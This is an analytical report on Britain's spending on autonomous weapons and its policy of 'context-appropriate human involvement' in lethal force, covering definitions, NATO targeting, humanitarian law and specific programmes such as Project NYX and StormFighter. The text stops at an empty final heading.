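# Britain's expansion of autonomous weapons and its policy on human involvement in lethal force

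## What autonomous weapons are and what the law asks of those who use them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have used crude versions for generations, such as landmines, which explode under whoever steps on them, long after the soldiers who laid them have left. Software can now do far more of the selecting and attacking than a pressure plate could, and cheap drones can carry it. Since 2022 British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Since 2025 the government has committed billions of pounds to AI-assisted targeting, armed drones and expendable weapons, which it hopes will let the forces strike faster and with fewer people. Whether the spending fits the policy is disputed, and much of the dispute is about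 which tasks the machine performs, when a person makes a decision, and what that person knows at the time.

### Autonomy as a property of functions

Governments do not agree on what counts as autonomous. The international relations scholar Christian Enemark writes in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* that the United States since 2012, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) since 2021, have used broad definitions close to the one above, which cover some existing weapons. Britain long reserved the word for a system capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without human oversight. Enemark argues that this definition seems to cover only machines run by some highly sophisticated future AI. A House of Lords committee criticised the mismatch in 2018 and, Airforce Technology reported, warned that Britain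 could stumble through a "semantic haze". By June 2023 Enemark saw signs that Britain's position was changing, since it had endorsed a UN proposal with wording closer to the American and ICRC definitions.

It helps to judge autonomy separately for each of a machine's functions (navigating, finding, selecting and attacking) rather than for the machine as a whole. Enemark follows common usage in calling selection and attack the "critical" functions, because they lead most directly to violence. A drone that takes off, flies and lands by itself raises few ethical worries if people still choose its targets and fire its weapons.

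| System | Navigating | Finding | Selecting | Attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Pilot, often with an autopilot | Crew, through the drone's cameras | Crew | Crew |
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Crew steers the ship | Radar and software | Software | Software, unless the crew stops it |
| One-way drone that searches an area | Software, within set boundaries | Sensor and software | Software | Software |
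| Targeting software that only recommends | Not applicable | Software | Software proposes, a person chooses | A person, with a separate weapon |

The Israeli-made Harpy, a one-way search drone, flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source and explodes. It needs no communication link to an operator, although its designers built in a time limit and geographical boundaries. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Laura Nolan, a software engineer who works with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, points out that the Harpy does not really use AI at all. Conversely, most weapons that contain AI are not autonomous, because people still perform the critical functions.

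Richard Moyes, a disarmament campaigner, gave a UK Parliament committee a definition that covers both the search drone and the missile defence. Both use sensors to determine specifically where and when force is applied. The person who switches them on knows roughly what they will attack, but not exactly which object or when. Nolan's campaign is mainly concerned with systems that target people, and does not want navies to give up missile defences, which fire at incoming weapons.

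Some weapons can move between these categories. Enemark warns about weapons that let an operator hand a critical function to the software by flicking a switch. The same drone may therefore be remotely piloted and autonomous at different times on the same day.

### The targeting cycle

An attack comes at the end of a long process, and people can make decisions at many points in it. British forces follow the six-phase cycle in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), as POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, explains in a briefing. The briefing is about the Digital Targeting Web, the programme to link British sensors, decision-makers and weapons. One of POST's hypothetical cases begins when a ground radar detects a suspected enemy tank.

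Phase one happens before anyone has seen the tank. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, approves broad sets of targets, such as armoured forces, and the commander sets aims and limits. In phase two, target development, intelligence staff identify, locate and describe the object, and legal advisers check that attacking it would be lawful. In POST's example, a reconnaissance drone flies over and confirms what the radar picked up. The commander, or a board acting for the commander, then validates the target.

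In phase three the staff work out which weapon would work and how much civilian damage it might cause. POST describes how software might match the tank to the best weapon nearby, such as another tank, an armed drone or artillery. In phase four the commander gives final approval to a prioritised list. In phase five the subordinate commands plan and carry out the mission, and they should call it off if the target turns out not to be military. In phase six staff assess whether the strike worked and whether it harmed civilians, and recommend a second attack if they think one is necessary.

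Most tanks, however, would move before a board could meet. For targets that appear unexpectedly, NATO uses a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. The radar finds the tank, the drone fixes its coordinates, and sensors track it while staff watch for civilians nearby. The "target" step includes the final approval to attack. A commander has the authority to give that approval and may be able to delegate it. For the most urgent targets, planners decide in advance who may approve a strike and how much collateral damage is acceptable, so that these decisions do not delay the attack.

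NATO already gains speed by making some decisions earlier. If a search drone finds, tracks and attacks a tank by itself, those decisions move earlier still. Nobody approves the strike on that particular tank, and the last human decision is to launch the drone, based on what the commander knows about the area at that point. With software that only recommends targets, a person still approves each strike, but the steps before approval go faster, so that person can have more strikes to review and less time for each.

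### In, on and out of the loop

The computer scientist Muffy Calder described to a UK Parliament committee a range from pure automation through degrees of autonomy, with people involved in the decisions to varying extents. Discussions of human control often express this involvement in three terms borrowed from engineering. When a person is "in the loop", as with a remotely piloted drone, the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. A person "on the loop" watches a weapon that attacks by itself, such as a ship's missile defence, and can step in to stop it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can approve or stop the attack once the weapon is active, as with a search drone that has no radio link.

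The terms describe a person's role in using a weapon, but not whether that person understands what it will do. Nolan told the Lords a story she had heard from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. Two navy pilots were on a training exercise, and one of them selected a tube holding a dummy missile and fired. A simple automatic system on the aircraft detected an obstruction in front of that tube and switched to another, which launched a live missile. The pilot was fully in the loop but did not know that the aircraft would fire a different missile.

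They also leave out time. An operator on the loop of a missile defence system may have only seconds to object. Enemark argues that real control requires enough time for someone to check, for instance, whether software has correctly tagged a target as legitimate. People under pressure also tend to accept what a machine suggests, which is known as automation bias. Nolan admitted to the committee that she had put a bug into her own code the week before because she had accepted bad advice from ChatGPT, and she called the hope of eliminating such bias "probably a pipe dream". Her example comes from programming, but there is little reason to expect tired people under fire to do better.

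An out-of-the-loop weapon may be under tighter human control than one whose operator approves each attack. The commander of a drone that can attack only radars, within a small area and for half an hour, may have a better idea of what it will hit than an operator who clicks through a rapid stream of recommendations. Much depends on how tightly people have limited the time, area and target type, and on whether the surroundings stay as they expected.

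### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs attacks in war whatever the weapon. Its central modern treaty on the conduct of hostilities is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Britain ratified in 1998 and is bound by. Three of its duties matter most here, and the UK government's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level* (2024) plainly defines two of them, distinction and proportionality.

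Distinction requires forces to tell fighters from civilians, and objects they may lawfully attack from those the law protects. Someone has to establish that the radar contact is an enemy tank and not a bulldozer, and that its crew are not surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian loss would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. It may therefore be lawful to strike a tank in an open field but unlawful to strike the same tank beside a crowded block of flats. NATO has a formal method for estimating collateral damage, but intends it to aid the commander's judgement, not replace it.

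Precaution concerns the steps an attacker takes to comply with the other two. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available. The duty to cancel is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall. Enemark's worry about the Harpy is an example. A radar is a lawful target, but people may walk up to it after launch, and the drone is apparently not built to abort its attack when they do.

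Lawyers disagree about whether a human must make these assessments for every strike. The protocol places the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which many take to mean people. Others think the rules require an analysis that a machine might one day perform as well as a person, or better. Enemark doubts that a machine could do this. He argues that a sensor can detect the shape of a rifle without any judgement of who is carrying it and why, and that no common unit exists for weighing a life against a military objective.

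Before any of this, Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes the British procedure. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's think tank, examine test results and technical documents, and two of them sign each review. They review a weapon when the ministry first commits money, when it commits to a full purchase and when the finalised equipment enters service. For urgent purchases, they may give their advice orally and write it up later.

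Software that processes target data also needs a review, even though it is not a weapon in the everyday sense. Reviewers can attach limits on use, and any change in a system's use or capability requires a further review, which is demanding for software that its makers update often. A favourable review establishes that a system can be used lawfully, but the commander must still apply the three duties to each attack. It is not fully clear how British officials expect commanders to do that with AI. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) find that the ministry has published detailed guidance on ethics but "remarkably little" on the law.

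### Chronology, 2022 to November 2026

- June 2022: The Ministry of Defence publishes its Defence AI Strategy and a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which sets the standard of context-appropriate human involvement.
- 31 January 2023: The House of Lords establishes its Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee, with Lord Lisvane in the chair.
- 1 December 2023: The committee publishes *Proceed with Caution*, which Computer Weekly reports the same month. It contains 36 conclusions and recommendations.
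- February 2024: Rishi Sunak's Conservative government replies in the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. Peers debate the committee's report on 19 April, as Hansard (2024) records.
- July 2024: Labour wins the general election and takes over the policy.
- November 2024: The Ministry of Defence issues JSP 936, its internal rules on dependable AI.
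- June 2025: The government publishes the Strategic Defence Review and accepts all 62 of its recommendations. Among them is the Digital Targeting Web, with a first usable version due in 2026 and delivery in 2027. Two parts of the ministry lead the work: the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command and the National Armaments Director Group.
- 30 June 2026: The government publishes the Defence Investment Plan, a four-year spending plan that funds the review's aims.
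- 16–21 November 2026: States meet in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which they discuss autonomous weapons. The 128 parties cannot agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They settle for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, notes that its legal status remains open.

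## The autonomous weapons Britain is buying

The government made its case for more autonomous weapons in the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 and gave their costs in the Defence Investment Plan a year later. It has published much more about the weapons' cost and range than about who will approve their strikes.

### The Strategic Defence Review

Three outsiders led the UK government's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025): Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary general, General Sir Richard Barrons and the foreign policy expert Fiona Hill. They argue that counting soldiers and vehicles is an outdated way to measure military power, and that lethality now comes from networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous equipment, "with military systems making decisions at machine-speed". The passage does not specify whether those decisions include picking out targets or only tasks such as navigation.

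John Healey, then defence secretary, wrote in his foreword that drones were killing more people in Ukraine than traditional artillery, and that whoever gets new technology to their forces quickest will win. He promised "land drone swarms" for the Army, autonomous fighters for the RAF, and a mixture of jets and drones for the Navy's aircraft carriers.

The reviewers thought the Army would probably need a "20-40-40" mix, which Army Technology describes as three layers. Crewed platforms would make up 20% of the mix. Another 40% would be "attritable" machines, which commanders hope to reuse but can accept losing. The remaining 40% would be disposable, including ordinary shells and rockets as well as one-way drones. The reviewers also wanted the crewed platforms to control uncrewed ones, so soldiers who now fight from one vehicle would also have to supervise other machines.

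### What the £5 billion pays for

*The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) commits over £5bn to autonomous systems in the four financial years to 2029–30, out of £298bn for defence as a whole. The previous figure was £4bn, according to *Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP keynote speech* (2026).

Much of this money is not for weapons. Minehunting is the largest item after the Navy's new fleet, at £1.1bn. Another £310m is for long-range surveillance, £230m for protecting seabed cables and pipelines, and £310m for an Uncrewed Systems Centre that will set common standards. These four items total nearly £2bn.

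The items that are plainly for weapons, or for aircraft that will carry them, come to about £1.1bn:

- £400m for the Land Lethality Pipeline, a range of cheap, expendable systems for the Army, the Commando Force and the Special Forces
- £300m to start a programme of autonomous jets
- £220m for Project NYX, which will give the Army armed drones to fly with its Apache helicopters
- at least £210m for one-way attack drones and similar munitions

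The rest is harder to classify. At least £1.3bn goes to a "hybrid" naval fleet, in which some of the uncrewed vessels will carry missiles and others only sensors. Almost £250m is for drones on aircraft carriers, £150m for ground vehicles and £50m for "air-launched effects", which include swarms of small drones. The £5bn is therefore not all for weapons that choose their own targets.

The government is also giving £100m to Taskforce RAID, a new unit that reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and is meant to get AI to the forces quickly, working in bursts of six to nine months. One of its four priorities is swarms of AI-enabled drones. Across the equipment budget, annual spending on novel "AI and autonomy" will rise from £380m to £1.3bn over the four years, while spending on novel "uncrewed systems" will fall by half. More of the later money may therefore go into software, although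 the plan does not define either category precisely.

All these figures are indicative, and the government may still postpone or cancel programmes. It also leaves out its most sensitive purchases, including details of what the Special Forces will get.

### What the plan contains on human involvement

The government's 81-page plan neither requires a person to approve each strike nor drops such a requirement. Four days after it came out, the aviation website MiGFlug reported a historic change in *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), claiming that one line of the plan would let at least some future weapons make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. MiGFlug does not quote the line, and the plan contains no such line.

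The government also does not repeat its standard of context-appropriate human involvement there, and its short public summary, *UK Defence Investment Plan*, omits it too. The omission is weak evidence of a change of policy, since a spending plan does not need to restate the rules on using weapons. But it is not reassuring either, because the same document includes details such as base WiFi and the Red Arrows' new jets.

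The plan comes closest to addressing human involvement in lethal force where the UK government promises a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI and "clear policy frameworks" on dependable AI and its responsible use, which it calls critical to keeping public trust. The Uncrewed Systems Centre will also work on a "regulatory pathway" for autonomous systems. Neither commitment specifies which decisions a person must make.

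Elsewhere, the plan refers to machines making decisions, with little explanation. Officials praise Proteus, an experimental submarine-hunting helicopter, for its ability to "make decisions, and act independently". The plan describes the Digital Targeting Web as a link between "sensors, deciders, and effectors", but does not specify that every decider will be a person. This language is too loose to be read as a targeting policy. Press releases and speeches contain more detail about how particular weapons are controlled.

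### Project NYX

The government has been most explicit about Project NYX, under which it wants up to 24 armed drones by 2030 to fly alongside the Army's upgraded Apaches. The drones would scout, find targets, strike them and carry out electronic warfare, such as jamming. Seven companies were competing in January 2026, and by May the government had cut the list to four: Anduril, BAE Systems, Tekever and Thales. It planned to choose up to two in the autumn to build prototypes.

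The UK government's January press release, *Futuristic helicopter drones programme advances as British based companies selected*, describes the principle as "command rather than control". The crew would give the drone a mission, and its AI would make independent decisions within the mission's limits. One of the release's opening points describes the project as helping to shape the future of "autonomous weapons systems", a phrase that British officials have often used more carefully.

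In May, the UK government said in *British-based firms lead the way for Apache helicopter support drones* that the drones would be "fully autonomous" and that pilots would not need to control them directly. But people would continue to make "all decisions which result in the use of weapons".

The two press releases are compatible if "fully autonomous" refers to flying and searching. On that reading, the crew tells the drone to search a valley for armoured vehicles, and the drone works out its own route but waits for permission before it fires. The wording is still unfortunate, since ministers promise that Britain will not develop "fully autonomous weapons".

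The assurance is also imprecise. Approving an attack on one particular tank is a decision that results in the use of weapons, but so is ordering a drone to destroy any tank in the valley before it has found one. The second order leaves the software to find and attack tanks without further approval. Most people would probably take the government to mean that a person approves each strike, but its wording does not exclude the broader kind of order.

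The government has also not specified whether the approval would come from the Apache's crew or from someone on the ground, or what that person would see before deciding. It has not explained what a drone should do if it finds a target and then loses its radio link. An Apache's two crew members already have to fly the helicopter and fire its weapons. If requests from several drones arrive at once, the crew may have little time to check each one.

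### StormFighter

The RAF's equivalent is a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters. The UK government expects these aircraft to extend the fighters' sensors, carry extra missiles and fly well ahead of the pilots. The plan's £300m pays for the start of the programme, and a demonstrator is due to fly by 2030. The government wants every combat squadron to have autonomous aircraft in the decade after that.

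Pollard announced the name, Storm Fighter, on 16 July 2026 and called the jet a "guardian angel" and an "attack dog" for the crewed fighters. He did not say who would approve its attacks. About a week later, in *Defence Secretary Wes Streeting MP keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit*, the new defence secretary, Wes Streeting, brought the target for a first flight forward to 2027. He described jets that fly five at a time, 500 miles ahead of "the Typhoon pilots controlling them", and cost a fifth as much as a Typhoon.

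Neither minister said more about human involvement than that a pilot would be "controlling" the jets. That could mean that the pilot picks each target and releases each missile, or that the pilot sends five aircraft to clear an area of airspace and leaves the targeting and firing to them. The difference matters because a pilot 500 miles away knows only what arrives over a data link, which any capable enemy will try to jam. If the jets need a pilot's approval to fire, jamming could leave them useless, so their designers will be under pressure to let them fire without it.

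The risk to civilians also depends on the mission, because a military aircraft in a war zone is usually easier to tell apart from its surroundings than a lorry in a town. The government lists both air defence and strike among the tasks for uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters. Axios reported in *British robo-wingmen are "very much today's business"* (2026) that Britain was giving its growing drone fleet spying, jamming and bombing roles.

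### One-way drones and swarms

The UK government offers hardly any detail about the control of its cheapest weapons. It will spend at least £210m on long-range, one-way drones for all three services, which it describes by price and range. That description could fit three kinds of drone. The first flies to coordinates a person has entered, much like a cheap cruise missile. An operator steers the second by video until it hits. The third searches an area and attacks whatever matches its instructions, as the Harpy does with radars. Only the third is an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense, and the government could spend the money on any mix of the three.

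The £400m Land Lethality Pipeline covers what the government calls "autonomous systems and weapons". The government wants some of them soon, with £50m going to RAPSTONE, the Army's rapid-purchase programme, within a year. It also wants a separate Uncrewed Systems Taskforce to put new equipment into the field "in weeks not years".

British troops have already practised with similar equipment. In May 2025, more than 2,500 soldiers took part in Exercise Spring Storm in Estonia, where the Army tested uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles in realistic conditions. It also used parts of Project ASGARD, its system for finding and striking targets faster, which will connect single-use drones, artillery and missiles. The government's account of the exercise covers speed and range but not how anyone approved the simulated strikes.

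Swarms complicate approval further. The £50m for air-launched effects will pay for "novel payloads" that crewed or uncrewed aircraft can drop, and the government's only example is swarms of small drones. Some of these drones may carry jammers or decoys instead of explosives. If they carry explosives, nobody could steer dozens of them individually. A person would have to approve the swarm's proposed targets one by one, which would slow it down, or approve the attack as a whole. If the aircraft releasing the drones is also uncrewed, the nearest person could be far from both the aircraft and the swarm.

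### Uncrewed ships and boats

The Navy wants a prototype uncrewed missile ship, the Type 91, by 2030. From the early 2030s such ships will work with uncrewed radar ships in a new air defence system, which will eventually replace the Type 45 destroyers. A new warship, the Common Combat Vessel, which the UK government calls "the central brain", will connect and control them. When a crewed ship's defences fire automatically, the people who can stop them are on board, but in the new system they would presumably be on another ship. The government has not specified whether that crew would release each missile or only supervise.

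The plan's most immediate example appears in a paragraph about the Navy's general progress. Britain is spending £120m this financial year on a multinational mission in the Strait of Hormuz, and part of that goes on fast autonomous boats to "sense, track, identify, and defeat potential threats". Those tasks cover most of the targeting cycle, and the government describes the equipment as already entering use. "Defeat" may mean that the boat shoots, jams an enemy drone or passes the target to a warship. The strait is full of merchant ships and small civilian craft, so it matters who confirms that a fast-moving boat is hostile.

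The table sets out what the plan, the two press releases and the ministers' speeches contain about each system.

| System | Funding | Who selects the target | Who approves the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project NYX drones | £220m | Not specified, though the drones will help find targets | A person, but possibly not for each target |
| StormFighter jets | £300m | Not specified | Not specified, though Typhoon pilots will "control" the jets |
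| One-way attack drones | At least £210m | Not specified | Not specified |
| Land Lethality Pipeline | £400m | Not specified | Not specified |
| Air-launched effects | £50m | Not specified | Not specified |
| Ground vehicles, some of them probably armed | £150m | Not specified | Not specified |
| Type 91 missile ships | Part of at least £1.3bn | Not specified | Not specified, though another warship will control them |
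| Drone boats for Hormuz | Part of £120m in 2026–27 | The boats will "identify" threats | Not specified |

Some of these gaps may have ordinary explanations. The forces may have classified rules for equipment they already use, and there may be no rules yet for a jet that has not flown. NYX and StormFighter are early enough in development that engineers can still build in an approval step or leave one out. The ministers who oversee that choice will not be the ones who launched the plan. The campaign group Drone Wars UK recorded in *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) that, by September 2026, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Streeting had replaced Dan Jarvis, who signed the plan's foreword.

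## The government's position that its policy already keeps humans involved

The government can defend these gaps by pointing to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a short policy statement that the Ministry of Defence published alongside the Defence AI Strategy in June 2022. The policy, which has an annex on lethal autonomous weapons, covers every British weapon able to choose its own targets. Under it, officials decide case by case how much human involvement each weapon needs, so they need not settle the matter when they announce the weapon's price.

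### The rule and the ways to satisfy it

Officials start from what they want AI to do for the forces, and they compare it to electricity. Engineers deal with electrical hazards as they design, build and run a major system, rather than first debating whether electricity makes it unsafe. The ministry wants its teams to treat AI the same way. It does not rule out AI in weapons, and it argues that early limits would be arbitrary and soon out of date.

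The policy requires any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry says this could mean, for example, that someone supervises the weapon in real time or controls it in advance by setting its operational parameters, such as where it may fly, for how long and what it may hit.

Setting limits in advance matters most for the expendable weapons that Britain is now buying. A commander who does this for a search drone may satisfy the policy even if nobody approves the strike. The policy therefore does not promise that a person will approve each attack, though the phrase "human involvement" may suggest otherwise.

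The ministry's example is a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship's defences may have to detect the threat and open fire faster than a person could react, so the ship could be sunk if someone had to approve the response first. POST notes that automatic air defences have been in use for over 20 years, in 89 countries by one estimate, and that Britain operates one called Phalanx.

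The ministry's default is "human-machine teaming", in which people and software divide the work. It denies that a "more autonomous" weapon is necessarily "more capable", and thinks software can often add speed and accuracy without being given much discretion.

The United Kingdom's 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* defines context as the purpose of using the weapon, the physical or digital environment, the likely threats, time, the risks in how the system behaves, and the regulations that apply. These factors are meant to shape the type and timing of human involvement.

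A missile defence system in mid-ocean does well on most of these factors. It fires at missiles, there are few civilians nearby, and the crew can switch it off. A drone searching a town for military lorries does worse on almost every factor. Civilian lorries look much like military ones, conditions in the streets can change while the drone is in the air, and its operator may lose contact. Under the government's approach, the drone would need far more human involvement than the missile defence system, and there may be no lawful way to use it.

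Neither document contains a method for weighing the factors when they conflict, which they often will. For example, a commander may well face a fast-moving enemy, which is a reason for less live supervision, on a crowded street, which is a reason for more.

### The five ethical principles

The 2022 policy also contains five principles for all military AI, from office software to weapons. The Ministry of Defence wrote them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months.

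- **Human-centricity:** Officials must assess how a system will affect people, for good and ill, over its whole life. The people in question include the targets of military action.
- **Responsibility:** Named people must answer for what a system does, and the ministry must set out how they control it and where that control ends.
- **Understanding:** The people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role, including how it may fail and when not to use it.
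- **Bias and harm mitigation:** Those responsible must look for unexpected harms and reduce them, including harms from skewed data and from systems that go on learning.
- **Reliability:** A system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and the ministry must keep testing it as it changes.

Responsibility is the principle that applies most directly to weapons. The ministry allows the level of control to vary but insists that people must be able to exercise judgement over a system's outcomes. It also gives officials a duty to refuse responsibility for a system unless they are satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. An officer who followed this rule could refuse a drone whose behaviour nobody can predict.

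The ministry accepts that some machine learning systems are too opaque for anyone to explain fully, and asks instead for an audit of either the system or its outputs. An audit may be enough for software that sorts photographs, but it is less reassuring for a weapon that will face situations its testers never tried.

The principles can also support using more AI. Under the principle of human-centricity, the ministry sees a strong ethical case for using AI systems that would lead to better outcomes, and thinks it might sometimes be unethical not to. If software could tell a tank from a school bus more reliably than a frightened gunner, the government would have a reason to use it.

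The ministry had outside help with the principles from an ethics panel that included the disarmament campaigner Richard Moyes, but the ministry says the panel did not help write its policy on lethal autonomous weapons. The long consultation therefore lends some authority to the five principles but very little to the annex, which is more disputed.

### How government scientists make the idea precise

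"Context-appropriate human involvement" is a vague phrase, and scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, have tried to turn it into something engineers can build and test. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, draws on four years of work by a NATO research group. They state that their paper does not represent ministry policy, but it is much more detailed than the policy.

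The paper uses the NATO group's working description of control. People have control over a system when they can make informed choices in time to influence it, so that it produces an effect they want or avoids one they do not want. The paper divides control into six dimensions, and a person can have more or less of each. The table applies these dimensions to a drone that searches for radars.

| Dimension of control | What it could mean for a drone that hunts radars |
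|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The commander can use a different weapon, or none |
| Ability to influence the system | The commander can limit its area, flight time and targets, or recall it |
| Time | The commander has long enough to check the plan before launch, or to step in afterwards |
| Understanding of the situation | The commander knows whether civilians live or work near the likely radar sites |
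| Understanding of the system | The commander knows how the drone recognises a radar and how good its data are |
| Ability to predict | The commander can foresee what it will do if the radar switches off or people walk up to it |

Boardman and McNeish do not think live supervision is always possible, or even desirable. An enemy may jam the radio link. The weapon may have to react too quickly, there may be too many weapons for the available staff, or the information may be too complex for anyone to absorb. In such cases control in advance may be the only option, but they accept it only if planners allow beforehand for the moral, ethical and legal problems that could come up. For the radar-hunting drone, someone would have to consider before launch that the technician might arrive afterwards, and either program the drone to abort or accept that it will not.

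People can exert or lose control over a weapon at each stage of its life. Politicians and senior officers set the law, policy and doctrine. Designers then decide which tasks the software will perform, and the two scientists think this stage may have the greatest effect. If designers leave out an abort function, for example, operators cannot add one at launch. Testers should check whether a person can control the weapon, as well as whether it works. Commanders train their staff and plan the mission, operators carry it out, and everyone reviews afterwards whether the weapon behaved as they intended.

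The most practical part of the paper is a set of draft requirements with bracketed placeholders. One would require a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project team would replace the placeholders with something measurable and then test it on real users. If a team wrote "20 seconds for each target", testers could check whether operators got 20 seconds and whether that was enough. Requirements like these would give "context-appropriate" a definite meaning for each weapon. The government's public statements about Project NYX and StormFighter contain no such requirements.

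Boardman and McNeish leave two large problems unresolved, and both are relevant to what Britain is buying. The first is that people may control each drone adequately and still lose control of the network that connects the drones, because linked systems interact in unexpected ways. The Digital Targeting Web will be such a network. The second is that the right level of control may change during an operation, so staff would have to reassess it quickly in the field.

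Procurement policy makes the second problem harder. James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, told the Lords that the ministry would initially aim for equipment that was about 70% of the ideal and improve it in service (UK Parliament, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023). This is a sensible way to buy software, but a judgement about human involvement may go out of date with the next upgrade. The United Kingdom accepts in its UN submission that control throughout a weapon's life must cover any changes made after it enters service.

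### Why the government refuses a fixed minimum

The government could avoid much of this complexity by setting a minimum requirement, such as a person approving every strike. Its reasons for not doing so include the hypersonic weapon, jamming, and the "vast range" of possible uses. A rule that suits an underwater mine-hunter may make no sense for a jet.

A better argument against a fixed rule is that people can obey it without controlling the weapon. Boardman and McNeish describe "nominal human control", in which a person is included mainly to satisfy a policy but has too little time, understanding or power to change what happens. That person may serve as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the machine as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A rule that requires a click before each strike would be easy to check, but operators could follow it by approving strikes without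 assessing them.

The government also told the UN that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, however autonomous, and that there is no gap for a new rule to fill. It thinks autonomous systems could even improve compliance with the law by giving commanders better evidence sooner. In the 2022 annex, the Ministry of Defence adds that international rules must leave room for rapid technical change, or they will become redundant or easy to evade.

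Some critics partly agree with the government. Enemark, for example, wants Britain to adopt meaningful human control as its standard, but accepts that the right level of control can vary between weapons and situations, and that milder forms may sometimes be enough.

These are good reasons not to require live approval of every strike, but weaker reasons to refuse any minimum requirement. The government could require a time limit and a boundary for every weapon that searches for its own targets. It could require live approval for attacks on people and exempt missile defence. Neither rule would stop a ship from defending itself against a hypersonic weapon. The ministry's only worked example is close to the easiest case for autonomy, because the target is a weapon in flight. The ministry gives no equivalent example for a drone that hunts vehicles on land. The worry about nominal control also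 supports a minimum. If operators may have too little time to think, one remedy is to guarantee them more, as the Dstl scientists' draft requirements would.

### The changing meaning of "fully autonomous"

Ministers also make a simpler promise, which they repeat more often than the rule on human involvement, that Britain does not possess fully autonomous weapons and has no intention of developing them. The scope of this promise depends on the definition of "fully autonomous", which the government has changed.

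Under the definition in the ministry's 2017 doctrine, which Enemark criticised as too narrow, the promise ruled out no weapon that anyone knew how to build, because the definition required a machine to understand "higher-level intent". Britain could have bought any number of Harpies without breaking the promise, since the Harpy does not understand intent.

The 2022 annex tied the pledge to human involvement instead. In it the ministry says that weapons that could identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement are unacceptable, then immediately makes the pledge. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign called it significant that the government recognised a line machines should not cross, but complained that the policy lacked detail.

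By 2024 the United Kingdom had told the UN that it defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate "without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". It added that no state should develop or deploy them.

The new definition is an improvement in one respect, because it can cover equipment that exists, whereas the old one covered an imaginary machine. It also partly answers Enemark's complaint that talk of "full" autonomy misses the danger of handing over many functions but not all of them. Someone could break the new pledge with a fairly simple weapon by using it carelessly enough.

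But under the new definition, the pledge excludes only weapons without appropriate human involvement, and the ministry decides what is appropriate for each weapon. Any weapon that the ministry judges to have enough human involvement is therefore not "fully autonomous", even if software finds, selects and attacks every target by itself.

So nobody can check the pledge by inspecting Britain's weapons. The same search drone might have appropriate human involvement over empty sea but not over a city, where it would therefore count as fully autonomous. Yet the government promises not to *possess* such weapons, as if full autonomy were a fixed feature like calibre or range.

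The second half of the definition adds little. In the same submission, the government says that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine and that humans remain responsible whatever the level of autonomy. If that is right, no weapon can ever operate "outside of human responsibility". The phrase rules out some weapons only if it is read more practically, to mean that nobody has recorded who is in charge of them.

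The pledge still clearly excludes a weapon that someone releases with no limits and no supervision, and it requires officials to make a judgement they might otherwise skip. The law of war relies on similar judgements. Its proportionality rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and few lawyers think that makes the rule worthless. But a court can examine whether an attack was proportionate, while the ministry both sets the standard of appropriate involvement and decides whether its own weapons meet it.

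### What happened to "meaningful human control"

Many states and campaigners want a different standard, meaningful human control, under which people must understand, limit and be able to answer for each use of force. Britain uses similar wording but has not quite adopted that standard. In the 2022 annex, the Ministry of Defence opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that refers to involvement instead of control.

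In 2024 the United Kingdom went further and told the UN that human involvement must produce "meaningful human control", enough to meet Britain's policies, its ethical principles and its duties under humanitarian law. This wording brings Britain close to the campaigners' position. However, the government judges whether control is meaningful partly by its own policies, and the main policy requires appropriate human involvement. This is circular, because involvement counts as appropriate if it produces meaningful control. Humanitarian law is the only independent standard, and lawyers disagree about how much human judgement it requires.

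### Ministers' answers since 2022

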